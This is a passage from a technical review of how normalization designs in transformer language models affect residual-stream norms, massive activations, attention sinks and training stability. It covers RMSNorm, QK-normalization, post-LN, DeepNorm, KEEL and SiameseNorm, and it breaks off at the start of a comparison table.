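McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed these values through training. They trained small pre-LN models, mainly one with 51 million parameters, and examined checkpoints of six open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

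Which entries become massive depends partly on chance. Three runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had no entry in common among their three largest. Within a run, the largest entries are established early. In the default run, the three entries that were largest at the end held the top ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000.

Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the share of the sink token's squared norm in its top three entries rose from 55% to 99%. These entries are also partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing any one of them lowered the attention weight on the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08.

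Weight decay limits how large the activations become. McClendon and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay. With weight decay and a constant learning rate, the median fell by 11% and the massive activation leveled off. When the learning rate also declined, the median fell by 18%.

They also varied the strength of weight decay across training runs. With stronger decay, the massive activation peaked earlier, and the peak's size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient roughly halved the peak. With no weight decay, no peak appeared before the run ended. Similarly, in the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275.

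McClendon and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between growth from the optimizer's updates and shrinkage from weight decay. This doesn't explain the later decline, when the norm of the weights that write the massive entry rose from 10.8 to 11.5 but the activation per unit of weight norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2. They could not establish why this ratio fell.

Another experiment supports the gradient explanation. Removing large entries one at a time changed the sink token's gradient in inverse proportion to the token's scale, whichever entry was removed. Removing the largest entry changed the scale by only about 5%. The gradient therefore depends on the scale of the whole token, and a method that suppresses one entry may leave most of that scale in place. These controlled tests come from the 51-million-parameter model, where many large entries have similar sizes. In fully trained Pythia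 models, a few entries are much larger than the rest, so the results may not transfer.

The ratio of the largest entry to the median is a poor measure of how much the largest entry grows. In the small model, the ratio kept rising after the massive activation had peaked, because the median fell faster than the massive activation did. *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024) found that in OLMo 7B, typical activations shrank during training while outliers grew.

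### Whether other designs remove massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared normalization designs in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. In the table, an attention head counts as having a sink if some token in the first half of the text receives more than 30% of the head's attention on average.

| Design | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
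|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich norm | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Output normalization with QK-normalization | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

DynamicTanh applies a bounded function to each entry separately, so a large entry cannot shrink the others. It matched pre-LN here, but in Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model it trained only at a low learning rate. Its final loss there was 2.216 instead of 1.964.

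Sandwich norm shrinks massive activations but doesn't eliminate them. These models have 4,096 entries per token, so a single activation of 3,818 gives a token a scale of at least about 60, and one of 520 still gives it a scale of at least 8. Output normalization limits each entry of a write to 64 times its gain. With gains of 1, an entry would need about eight writes concentrated on it to reach 520, but larger gains raise the limit, so fewer writes could be enough.

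Gemma 3 normalizes both inputs and outputs, yet Owen and colleagues report activations too large for a 16-bit number format with a maximum of about 65,500. These activations grow over many layers in several Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, whereas *House of Cards* (2024) describes a single early jump in Llama and Mistral models.

Owen and colleagues found massive activations in the pre-LN model OLMo 7B but none in OLMo 2 7B, which combines output normalization with QK-normalization. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the combination's effect than the controlled experiment.

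Post-LN changes where massive activations appear. In small post-LN models, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found them in the vector just before normalization but not in the residual stream after it. Post-LN computes its scale from the vector before normalization, so tokens can have similar norms in the stream even when they were scaled by different amounts. Attention sinks remained in 13.5% of heads, compared with 18.2% in pre-LN.

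Attention Residuals, which bound the norm by averaging earlier writes, don't solve the problem either. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2 1B has stronger sinks and larger outliers with Attention Residuals than in its standard version.

Attention sinks can survive without massive activations. In GPT-2 Medium, removing LayerNorm evened out the norms but reduced the share of heads with a sink only from 55.3% to 45.3%. Conversely, when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model only on predictions at positions beyond the first 1,024, the share of heads with a sink fell to 13%, but the largest activation rose to 38,470.

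Giving attention heads another way to produce little output can remove both attention sinks and very large activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept ordinary pre-LN but added a gate to each head that scales its output according to the current token. Only 6.4% of heads then had a sink, the largest activation was 186, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. Adding a learned key and value to absorb unneeded attention worked less reliably. In Owen and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest activation was 1,512 with this addition and 1,416 without it.

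## RMSNorm and QK-normalization, which leave the stream unbounded

Many recent language models use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, and some also normalize the queries and keys inside each attention head. Neither change rescales the residual stream itself or limits the size of what each layer adds to it, so the stream can still grow in a pre-LN model. Both changes, however, affect which scales an analyst has to account for.

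### RMSNorm is LayerNorm without a projection

Let **1** be the vector whose entries are all 1. Any vector x splits into a part along **1** and a part orthogonal to it:

x = μ**1** + x⊥

Here μ is the mean of the entries. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, show that subtracting the mean removes exactly the part along **1** and leaves x⊥. The rest of LayerNorm is the same as RMSNorm, so leaving aside the gain and the bias,

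LayerNorm(x) = RMSNorm(x⊥)

Because the two parts are orthogonal, their squared norms add. Dividing by d gives the relation between the two scales (ignoring ε):

r² = σ² + μ², or σ = r sin θ

where θ is the angle between x and the all-ones vector. For the vector (9, 1, 3, 3) used earlier, this angle is only 37 degrees, which is why its scales of 3 and 5 are so far apart. At 80 degrees they differ by 1.5%, and at 90 degrees they are equal.

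The angle between a random vector with 4,096 entries and the all-ones vector is usually within a degree or two of 90 degrees, and the scales used by LayerNorm and RMSNorm then agree to within about 0.1%. A massive activation barely changes this, because the angle is still about 89 degrees when a single entry makes up nearly the whole vector.

The stream of a trained model isn't random, so Gupta and colleagues measured its angle to the all-ones vector. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm (Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B). In six of them, the angle for vectors entering the normalization layers averaged 90 degrees, with very little spread. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where LayerNorm does remove a component along the all-ones vector, so the norm of the raw stream divided by √d overstates the number LayerNorm divides by.

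They also trained pairs of GPT-2-style models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters that differed only in the type of normalization. In the 1-billion-parameter pair, the average angle to the all-ones vector was 90 degrees at every checkpoint with either type. The angles to two randomly chosen vectors were also about 90 degrees, so the all-ones vector doesn't seem to be special. Subtracting the mean removes little in most of these models, and RMSNorm gets almost the same result with less computation.

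### What the swap changes

Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm removes only a fixed linear projection, which the neighboring weights can absorb. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) therefore treats the LayerNorm and RMSNorm versions of a pre-LN transformer as equivalent.

Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm also changes how zeros in the stream are normalized. RMSNorm keeps zeros at zero. LayerNorm's output doesn't change when the same number is added to every entry, so only an entry's distance from the mean matters. For example, RMSNorm turns (6, 0, 2, 0) into (1.90, 0, 0.63, 0), while LayerNorm turns it into (1.63, −0.82, 0, −0.82). If a write to the stream has a zero in some entry, it contributes nothing to that entry of the normalized vector under RMSNorm, but under LayerNorm it contributes the negative of the write's mean, divided by the scale.

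Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm doesn't change where normalization is placed, and the residual stream still adds up every write, so its norm can grow as before. RMSNorm models also don't have more even norms across tokens. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compares the first token's norm with that of other tokens and reports the largest ratio at any layer. This ratio ranged from 10 to 42 in five Pythia models, which use LayerNorm, but was 203 in Mistral 7B and 310 in Llama-3.1 8B, which use RMSNorm. Other differences between the models could explain this gap, such as the special token that Llama's tokenizer puts at the start of a text.

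### How QK-normalization works

In each attention head, the model multiplies a token's normalized stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives an attention score, also called an attention logit. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix.

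Long queries and keys produce large scores, and the softmax weights depend on the differences between scores, even when those differences are small relative to the scores themselves. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry, Dachapally et al., 2020) gives the example of scores of 760, 752 and 750, where the first token gets 99.96% of the weight although its score is only about 1% higher than the others.

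QK-normalization divides every query and key by its norm, which turns the dot product into a cosine between −1 and 1. Cosines alone are too close together for a head to ignore irrelevant tokens, so the method multiplies them by a learned number, which starts at about 12 for texts of 72 tokens. On five translation tasks, the method improved the average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by 0.93 over an earlier model. The earlier model also replaced LayerNorm with a different normalization, so the gain may not come from QK-normalization alone.

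In 2023, the developers of ViT-22B, a large vision transformer, adopted QK-normalization because large attention scores had made training diverge. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, list Chameleon (2024), OLMo 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 (all 2025) among the models that use it. In November 2026 they called it a common component of large language models. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) adapts it to a type of attention that avoids storing full keys.

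Current versions usually apply RMSNorm to each query q and key k. If these have d_h entries, then

q′ = γ_q ⊙ q / RMS(q)

k′ = γ_k ⊙ k / RMS(k)

score = q′ · k′ / √d_h

Each token and head has its own scale, but the heads of a layer commonly share the gains γ_q and γ_k. The gains are optional, and *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) uses a version without them that adds no parameters and can be introduced partway through a training run. After normalization, many models rotate q′ and k′ by angles that depend on the token's position, which doesn't change their norms.

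With all gains at 1, *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) notes, the normalized query and key each have norm √d_h. The score can therefore be at most √d_h in absolute value. With other gains, the bound is

|score| ≤ √d_h · max|γ_q| · max|γ_k|

For instance, suppose a head has 64 entries per query, all gains are 1, and one key out of 4,096 points in the same direction as the query while the rest are orthogonal to it. The matching key gets a score of 8 and 42% of the attention. If all gains are 2, its score is 32 and it gets practically all of the attention. A model can still learn very sharp attention, but it has to raise the gains. Making the query and key matrices larger has no effect, because the normalization cancels their overall size.

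Some models compute one scale for the queries of all heads together and another for the keys. According to *SwiftQK* (2026), several recent series of open language models do this. This makes the bound much looser, because a single head can hold most of the combined vector's norm. With 32 heads of 128 entries each and gains of 1, an attention score could in principle reach 362, compared with 11.3 when each head has its own scale.

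### Why the writes can still grow

The attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so their weighted average of the value vectors can't be longer than the longest one. Its maximum length therefore depends on the value matrix, and the output matrix determines how much of that length reaches the stream. *DeepNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proves for a single head that the query and key matrices don't change the bound on the attention output. *YuLan-Mini* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) bounds the variance of what attention adds to the stream by the variances of the value and output weights. QK-normalization doesn't change the value or output matrices, and it isn't applied to the MLP blocks.

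Below that bound, the attention pattern affects the size of a write. If 100 values are orthogonal and have norm 1, attending equally to all of them gives an average of norm 0.1, while attending to just one gives norm 1. QK-normalization could therefore make writes smaller by spreading attention more evenly, or larger if the gains grow, but neither effect would limit the stream's norm.

QKV-normalization, which *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses in the attention block, normalizes the values as well as the queries and keys. This bounds a head's output before the output matrix multiplies it. The residual stream can still grow, because a large output matrix can produce a large write and many writes can add up.

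### Indirect effects on the norm

QK-normalization can keep writes from exploding in training runs that would otherwise fail. In *Methods of improving LLM training stability*, Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an 830-million-parameter model at increasingly high learning rates. In a run that diverged, the attention and MLP block outputs both had more than twice the norm they had in a stable run. They then tested where normalization helped most.

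| Normalization added to pre-LN | Highest learning rate without divergence | Perplexity at a normal learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 11.19 |
| Queries and keys | 0.04 | 10.84 |
| Queries, keys and both sublayers' outputs | 0.04 | 10.87 |
| Queries, keys and values, with none before attention | 0.06 | 10.85 |

Normalizing the sublayers' outputs directly limits what they write to the residual stream, but it allowed no higher learning rate than QK-normalization alone. Rybakov and colleagues conclude that the divergence starts with the queries and keys, which would make the large writes a consequence of it.

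The likely cause is a feedback loop. The gradient that updates the query matrix is larger when the key matrix is large, and vice versa, so each can drive the other's growth. Zhuo and colleagues show that with QK-normalization, their bound on either gradient no longer depends on the other matrix. Hu and colleagues describe the same loop and trace growth in the hidden states to exploding attention scores. In their experiments, QK-normalization stopped the explosion of scores and gradients, but it made training take 34% longer, so they used other methods in the final model instead.

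In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), removing QK-normalization caused the study's only divergence. The benefit of QK-normalization in already stable runs is less clear. Tao and colleagues found that it lowered validation loss from 4.19 to 4.10 in a model with 190 million parameters, but made almost no difference in models with 760 million to 7 billion parameters.

### Residual norms with and without QK-normalization

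The experiments on massive activations described earlier tested QK-normalization only in combination with output normalization. Gahtan and colleagues separated the two in a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, which normally uses both. They trained each variant from scratch three times and measured how much larger the first token's norm was than other tokens' norms.

| Variant | Largest first-token norm ratio | Validation loss |
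|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.48 | 5.06 |
| Without QK-normalization | 1.79 | 5.07 |
| Without output normalization | 5.50 | 5.08 |

Removing QK-normalization raised the ratio slightly, while removing output normalization nearly quadrupled it, so output normalization is the more likely reason the combination suppressed massive activations. Training lasted only a few hundred million tokens, and differences could grow later. The ratio also compares tokens with one another, so it doesn't measure whether QK-normalization changes how fast the stream grows with depth. In an untrained 4-billion-parameter version, removing QK-normalization left the ratio at 1.00.

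QK-normalization doesn't prevent extreme values in released models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 models. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 both introduced QK-normalization to their families, yet the largest activation rose from 30,848 in Qwen2.5-32B to 35,328 in Qwen3-32B, and from 157,696 in Gemma 2 27B to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. The comparison doesn't suggest that QK-normalization caused the increase, because many other things changed between generations, and the Gemma 3 model was instruction-tuned while the Gemma 2 model was not.

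*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that in Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the norm of a token with massive activations keeps rising after the layer where those activations appear, while in Qwen3 models it peaks sharply at that layer. This difference too could come from any of the other differences between the families.

### The scale that cancels from attention scores

QK-normalization has a more definite effect on circuit analysis. In a pre-LN model, the attention block receives the stream x divided by a scale s. With the gain folded into the query matrix W and no biases, the query is Wx/s. Normalization ignores the overall size of its input, so

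Norm(Wx / s) = Norm(Wx)

The same holds for the key, so the scale of the preceding normalization cancels, and an analyst can compute the attention pattern from the raw stream without knowing that scale. If that normalization is LayerNorm, x stands for the centered stream.

Tao and colleagues prove that the size of the attention block's input does not affect the scores if ε is zero. For a positive ε, they show that the effect shrinks with the cube of the input's size. If the query has a root mean square of 1 and ε is 0.000001, doubling the query's length before normalization changes the normalized query by less than one part in a million.

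Biases prevent the cancellation. If the model computes Wx/s + b, the scale s determines the size of Wx/s relative to b, and no later normalization can undo that. The bias in LayerNorm has the same effect.

The cancellation matters most when a component unrelated to a head dominates the scale. In the earlier example of a vector with 4,096 entries, one entry of 1,000 raised the scale from 0.5 to 15.6. Suppose an analyst removes that entry, and a head's key matrix gives it zero weight. The token's key and all attention scores computed from it in that head then become 31 times larger, unless the model uses QK-normalization, which keeps the scores unchanged.

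The values still depend on the scale s. A head's output is a weighted average of terms W_V x/s, so anyone tracing what the head writes must hold s fixed for every token it attends to.

### The new scales

In exchange, QK-normalization introduces a scale for every query and every key. Written in terms of the raw streams of tokens i and j, and leaving out the position-dependent rotation, the score is

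score = (γ_q ⊙ W_Q xᵢ) · (γ_k ⊙ W_K xⱼ) / (√d_h · RMS(W_Q xᵢ) · RMS(W_K xⱼ))

Ordinary attention has the same kind of numerator but divides it by the two scales from the preceding normalization. If an analyst freezes those scales, the score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each token's stream when the other stays fixed, so it splits into one term for every pair of writes. Freezing them doesn't help with QK-normalization because they have already canceled. The new denominators depend on both streams and on the head. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 key heads has 40 of these denominators per token, while ordinary attention has one scale per token.

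A query's scale multiplies all of its scores by the same number, so it changes how sharply the head attends but not which token ranks first. Each key has its own scale, which can change the ranking. Researchers who predict what a head attends to by multiplying its query and key weight matrices can therefore ignore the query's scale but not the keys'.

In ordinary attention, a model can make many queries attend more to a token by giving its key a large norm. To test whether models do this, Tao and colleagues exchanged key norms between texts while keeping every key's direction. In a 190-million-parameter model with ordinary attention, the loss rose by 0.188. With QK-normalization it rose by only 0.00012, as expected, since the norms were already nearly equal. A model with QK-normalization has to express a token's importance through the key's direction.

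Intervening on the residual stream also changes the scales that QK-normalization divides by. Suppose a head's keys have two entries, its gains are 1, and its normalized query is (1.41, 0). One write contributes (3, 0) to a token's key and another contributes (0, 4). The full key is (3, 4), its root mean square is 3.54, and the attention score, after the usual division by √2, is 0.85. The second write contributes nothing to the dot product, so removing it leaves the score at 0.85 if the key's scale is frozen. If the model recomputes the scale, the score rises to 1.41.

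Removing a write w changes the key's scale by a fraction of at most ‖W_K w‖/‖W_K x‖. This is the earlier bound for the stream's scale, applied only to the part of the stream that the head reads. A write that makes up 2% of the stream can make up half of a key. In an induction circuit, for example, the early head writes into the part of the stream that the later head's key matrix reads. Removing that write may barely change the stream's scale but change the key's scale considerably, so the fixed-scale approximation can fail for the components that matter most to the circuit.

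## How post-LN and DeepNorm reset the norm at every sublayer

Post-LN, the arrangement in the first transformer, normalizes the residual stream itself after every addition, so the stream can't keep growing as it can with QK-normalization. The drawback is that each later normalization rescales all earlier sublayer outputs again.

### A fixed length after each sublayer

The post-LN update is

x_new = Norm(x + F(x))

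With RMSNorm, the normalized vector has norm √d before the gain acts on it, whatever the sublayer wrote. The gain then stretches or shrinks each entry, so

√d · min|γᵢ| ≤ ‖x_new‖ ≤ √d · max|γᵢ|

If every gain is 1, every token's vector leaves every sublayer with norm √d, which is about 28 when the vector has 768 entries. Unequal gains let the norm vary a little between tokens, since a token whose large entries have large gains ends up with a larger norm. LayerNorm's bias can raise the upper bound by at most the bias's own norm.

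The scale is the root mean square of x + F(x), and post-LN doesn't fix that number. If the stream has a root mean square of 1 and the write is ρ times as long as the stream, at an angle θ to it, then

scale = √(1 + ρ² + 2ρ cos θ)

This can lie between |1 − ρ| and 1 + ρ. The table shows three possible writes to a stream whose value is (1, 1, 1, 1), using RMSNorm with gains of 1.

| Write | Sum | Scale | New stream | Part that comes from the old stream |
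|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 1.41 | (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0) | 0.71 in each entry |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.5 in each entry |
| (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 in each entry |

All three new streams have norm 2 even though the scales differ by up to a factor of four, so equal norms in a post-LN stream are not evidence of equal scales.

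### How old contributions fade

Treat the scales as constants and set all gains to 1. After n sublayers, the stream is then

xₙ = x₀/(σ₁σ₂…σₙ) + w₁/(σ₁σ₂…σₙ) + w₂/(σ₂…σₙ) + … + wₙ/σₙ

where x₀ is the embedding, wᵢ is the write of sublayer i and σᵢ is the scale that follows it. If every write is orthogonal to the stream and equally long, every scale is √2, and an old contribution loses 29% of its length at each sublayer. After 48 sublayers, or 24 layers, the embedding has shrunk by a factor of 2²⁴, to about 0.00000006 of its original length. The ten most recent writes make up 99.9% of the stream's squared norm. In a pre-LN model with 48 orthogonal writes as long as the embedding, the final normalization divides everything by the same factor of 7, so the first write counts as much as the last.

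How fast the stream loses old contributions depends heavily on the size of the writes. If each write is 30% as long as the stream, 13% of the embedding survives 48 sublayers. A pre-LN stream with writes of the same relative size loses old contributions just as fast, because its final normalization divides by all the accumulated growth at once. The designs differ when writes keep the same absolute size. A pre-LN stream keeps growing, so each new write matters less, whereas a post-LN stream returns to the same length after every sublayer, so each new write displaces as much as the one before.

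The formula covers only direct contributions. Information from an early write can last much longer if later sublayers read it and write it again.

BERT-large, a post-LN model, depends more on its late layers, as did the smaller post-LN model in the earlier layer-removal comparison. *Mix-LN* (Li, Yin and Liu, 2024) removed single layers from BERT-large and tested it on answering questions about a text. Removing an early layer hurt performance far less than removing a late one, and removing layer 2 or 3 slightly improved it. This pattern would appear if the early layers' contributions faded, but also if those layers never trained properly.

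### Why deep post-LN models are hard to train

During training, the gradient travels backward through the same normalizations. For a vector z that enters RMSNorm with gains of 1, the derivative is

(√d / ‖z‖) · (I − zzᵀ / ‖z‖²)

The first factor is 1 divided by the scale, and the second removes the direction of z and leaves all other directions unchanged. A gradient that follows the main path through n sublayers is therefore multiplied by 1/(σ₁σ₂…σₙ), the same factor that shrinks an old contribution in the forward pass. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) gives this factor as 2^(−L/2) for L sublayers, which is again 0.00000006 for 48 sublayers.

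This estimate leaves out the gradient that passes through the sublayers, which can offset part of the shrinkage, but measurements are consistent with it. In a 130-million-parameter post-LN model at the start of training, Li and colleagues found large gradients in the late layers and near-zero gradients in the early layers. The pre-LN version had the opposite pattern.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced DeepNorm in 2022, investigated what triggers the training failure. They trained two post-LN translation models, each with 18 encoder layers and 18 decoder layers. The only difference was that one model's initial weights were reduced in the lower layers, divided by 18 in the first layer, by 17 in the second and so on. Only that model converged, even though it had larger gradients in its last layers than the ordinary model, which rules out exploding gradients there as the cause.

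In measurements taken during training, the ordinary model's output jumped away from its starting point in the first few steps and then hardly moved. The vectors entering its normalization layers also became much longer than √512, or about 23, the norm they would have if the scale were 1. A normalization layer's derivatives shrink as its input vectors get longer, so the gradient faded and the model could not recover from its bad start. Either smaller initial weights or a warm-up phase kept the first updates small enough to avoid this.

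Post-LN keeps the residual stream's norm near √d, so those long vectors must have come from the sublayers' writes, which can evidently be large even when the stream is bounded.

### DeepNorm

DeepNorm gives the old stream more weight in the sum:

x_new = Norm(αx + F(x))

Here α is a constant above 1 that depends only on the number of layers. A second constant, β, is below 1 and multiplies the initial weights of the MLP blocks and of the value and output matrices in attention. The query and key matrices keep their usual initialization because they don't affect the bound on attention's output.

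To derive the two constants, Wang and colleagues reduce each sublayer to two numbers, v and w, whose product sets the size of its write. A decoder-only model with M layers has 2M sublayers. If a training step changes the weights of sublayer i by Δθᵢ, their theorem limits the change in the model's output to

Σ (√(vᵢ² + wᵢ²) / α) · ‖Δθᵢ‖

summed over all sublayers. In plain gradient descent, ‖Δθᵢ‖ is the learning rate η times the size of the gradient, which under their assumptions is at most about √(v² + w²)/α. If all sublayers have the same v and w, the limit becomes

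η · 2M · (v² + w²) / α²

In ordinary post-LN, where α, v and w all start at 1, this equals 4Mη and grows with depth. To remove the dependence on depth, 2M(v² + w²)/α² has to equal 1. Many combinations satisfy this. Wang and colleagues divide the work evenly between the two constants by choosing α² = √(2M) and v² + w² = 1/√(2M). Setting v = w = β then gives

α = (2M)^(1/4) and β = (8M)^(−1/4)

With 24 layers, DeepNorm sets α to 2.63 and β to 0.27. If a sublayer's output is orthogonal to the stream and has the same norm, adding it to α times the stream gives a vector √(2.63² + 1) = 2.82 times as long as the stream. Normalization then divides by 2.82, so the old stream keeps 2.63/2.82, or 93%, of its length at each sublayer and about 4% after 48 sublayers.

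At initialization, the writes are much smaller, about β² = 0.07 of the stream's length. The scale that LayerNorm divides by is then within 3% of α whatever the direction of the write, and within 0.04% if the write is orthogonal to the stream. This makes the scale almost the same for every token in an untrained DeepNorm model, and 98% of the embedding remains after 48 orthogonal writes. The design doesn't preserve this during training, because β sets only the starting weights.

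The theorem concerns how much the output changes in one training step, not the growth of the residual stream, which the normalization already prevents for any value of α. Chen and Wei misread the purpose of the constants when they describe DeepNorm as a method for bounding the size of the output.

The derivation is also rough. It treats the stream as a single number and applies to very small steps of plain gradient descent just after initialization, while real training runs use the Adam optimizer. Wang and colleagues checked the prediction on narrow translation models with 6 to 100 layers in both the encoder and the decoder. As depth increased, the output change stayed nearly constant with DeepNorm but exploded with ordinary post-LN.

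### A thousand layers in 2022

DeepNorm's first results were about depth. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English to German.

| Encoder + decoder layers | Pre-LN | DeepNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| 18 + 18 | 28.1 | 28.8 |
| 50 + 50 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| 100 + 100 | 27.4 | 28.9 |

Ordinary post-LN scored 28.1 with 6 + 6 layers, slightly more than DeepNorm, but it could not train with 50 + 50. DeepNorm's benefit was making deep models trainable, though going beyond 18 + 18 layers barely improved the score on this task.

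Wang and colleagues trained a DeepNorm model for multilingual translation with 1,000 layers, or 2,500 sublayers, about ten times the depth of earlier transformers. On a test with 100 languages, it averaged 32.1 BLEU, compared with 31.1 for their 200-layer model and 27.7 for an earlier 48-layer model. The 1,000-layer model also had 15 times as many parameters as the 48-layer one, so comparing those two doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

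### DeepNorm and Mix-LN in language models

Developers of large language models mostly stayed with pre-LN, and later comparisons partly support this choice. Li and colleagues trained Llama-style models of four sizes and measured perplexity.

| Parameters | Post-LN | DeepNorm | Pre-LN | Mix-LN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 35.18 | 34.87 | 34.77 | 33.12 |
| 130 million | 26.95 | 27.17 | 26.78 | 26.07 |
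| 250 million | 1,409 | 22.77 | 21.92 | 21.39 |
| 1 billion | 1,412 | 1,411 | 18.65 | 18.18 |

A perplexity above 1,400 means training failed. All methods used the same learning rate at a given size, so DeepNorm might have trained at a lower one. DeepNorm also doesn't always fail at around 1 billion parameters. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SiameseNorm*, trained a DeepNorm model with 1.3 billion parameters at twice the learning rate of the failed run. It finished with a perplexity of 11.47, compared with 10.84 for pre-LN. Training diverged only when they doubled the rate again.

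Chen and Wei found a much lower learning rate limit for DeepNorm. They raised the learning rate steadily until training broke down. In models with 64 sublayers, this happened at 0.00035 for DeepNorm and 0.0077 for pre-LN. They also counted unusually slow progress as a breakdown, which may explain some of the disagreement. In all three studies, DeepNorm was less stable than pre-LN.

Mix-LN, the last column of the table, uses post-LN in the first quarter of the layers and pre-LN in the rest. Post-LN gives late layers strong gradients and early layers weak ones, and Mix-LN is meant to even this out. In a 24-layer model, it leaves 12 normalizations on the main path, compared with 48 in full post-LN. If each one divides the gradient by √2, together they shrink it to 1/64 of its size.

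Mix-LN only delays the growth of the residual norm. The stream returns to a fixed length after every sublayer through layer 6, then can grow freely over the other 18.

Mix-LN's performance depends on the proportion of layers that use post-LN. At 1 billion parameters, its perplexity was 18.18 with post-LN in a quarter of the layers and 18.86 with post-LN in half of them, the latter slightly worse than pre-LN. At 7 billion parameters, stable training required a longer warm-up and post-LN in 2 of 32 layers, and that run lasted only 13,000 steps.

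### KEEL and its large multiplier

Several papers returned to post-LN in 2026. Chen and Wei propose a design called KEEL:

x_new = Norm(Lx + F(Norm(x)))

The multiplier is L, the total number of sublayers, instead of the fourth root of L. The table compares how much of an old contribution remains after 48 sublayers if all gains are 1 and each write is orthogonal to the stream and as long as the stream.

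| Design | Multiplier on the old stream | Scale | Left after 48 sublayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | 1 | 1.41 | 0.000006% |
| DeepNorm | 2.63 | 2.82 | 4% |
| KEEL | 48 | 48.01 | 99% |

The gradient along the main path keeps the same fraction. Chen and Wei argue that gradients no longer vanish because this fraction approaches 100% as L grows.

KEEL also normalizes each sublayer's input, although the stream has already been normalized. The second normalization would change nothing if all gains were equal, but the gain on the main path changes the vector's length between the two. Chen and Wei first tried the large multiplier without the input normalization, and training was more stable than with DeepNorm but worse than with pre-LN.

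The calculation assumes that writes stay about as long as the stream, which can't remain true if the model is to use its depth. With 512 sublayers, 512 orthogonal writes of that length would add up to only 4% of the original stream's length. A trained model therefore probably makes its writes much longer, or shrinks the main path through its gains. Chen and Wei's removal tests support this. Removing single KEEL layers raised perplexity, and removing early layers raised it more than in pre-LN. If the writes become long relative to the stream, the scale will vary more than the table suggests.

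The same tests suggest that late layers in pre-LN models are not weak by every measure. In Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B, and Chen and Wei's own pre-LN model, removing a later layer hurt perplexity more than removing an earlier one, except among the first few layers. Sun and colleagues had found that removing later layers hurt MMLU accuracy less. Late layers may matter more for predicting exact wording than for choosing among four answers.

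KEEL scored higher than pre-LN at every depth, on average over 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Sublayers | Pre-LN | KEEL |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| 128 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| 512 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
| 1,024 | 57.9 | 60.9 |

Chen and Wei count sublayers as layers, so their deepest model has 512 layers in the usual sense. They also trained 3-billion-parameter models with 512 sublayers on a trillion tokens. KEEL scored 62.5 in that comparison, and pre-LN scored 58.7.

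Part of that lead may come from the learning rate. In the trillion-token run, KEEL trained at a peak rate 50% higher than pre-LN, because pre-LN's loss had spiked. In shorter runs with equal rates, KEEL led by 1.0 point at the lowest rate and by 3.2 at the highest. Pre-LN improved by 2.9 points when its rate doubled to that highest value, despite the spikes. Chen and Wei advise against KEEL when training data is scarce, and expect smaller gains in models that are wide relative to their depth. They add that wider models may need a larger multiplier.

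### Keeping two streams

SiameseNorm avoids the choice between a stable gradient and a bounded stream by carrying two streams. Both begin as the embedding. At each sublayer, the model computes

w = F(X + Norm(Y))

X_new = Norm(X + w)

Y_new = Y + w

X behaves like a post-LN stream and Y like a pre-LN stream, and they share every sublayer. The model's final output is X + Norm(Y). The full version also normalizes the combined input of each sublayer and divides the write by √(l + 1) before adding it to X, where l is the layer number.

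That division slows the fading considerably. Suppose l counts sublayers from zero, and each write is orthogonal to X and as long as X before the division. The squared scales are then 2/1, 3/2, 4/3 and so on. Their product after 48 sublayers is 49, so the embedding keeps 1/√49 = 1/7 of its length, the same share as in the pre-LN example above.

Li and colleagues compared the designs in models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows perplexity at three learning rates.

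| Learning rate | Post-LN | DeepNorm | Pre-LN | SiameseNorm |
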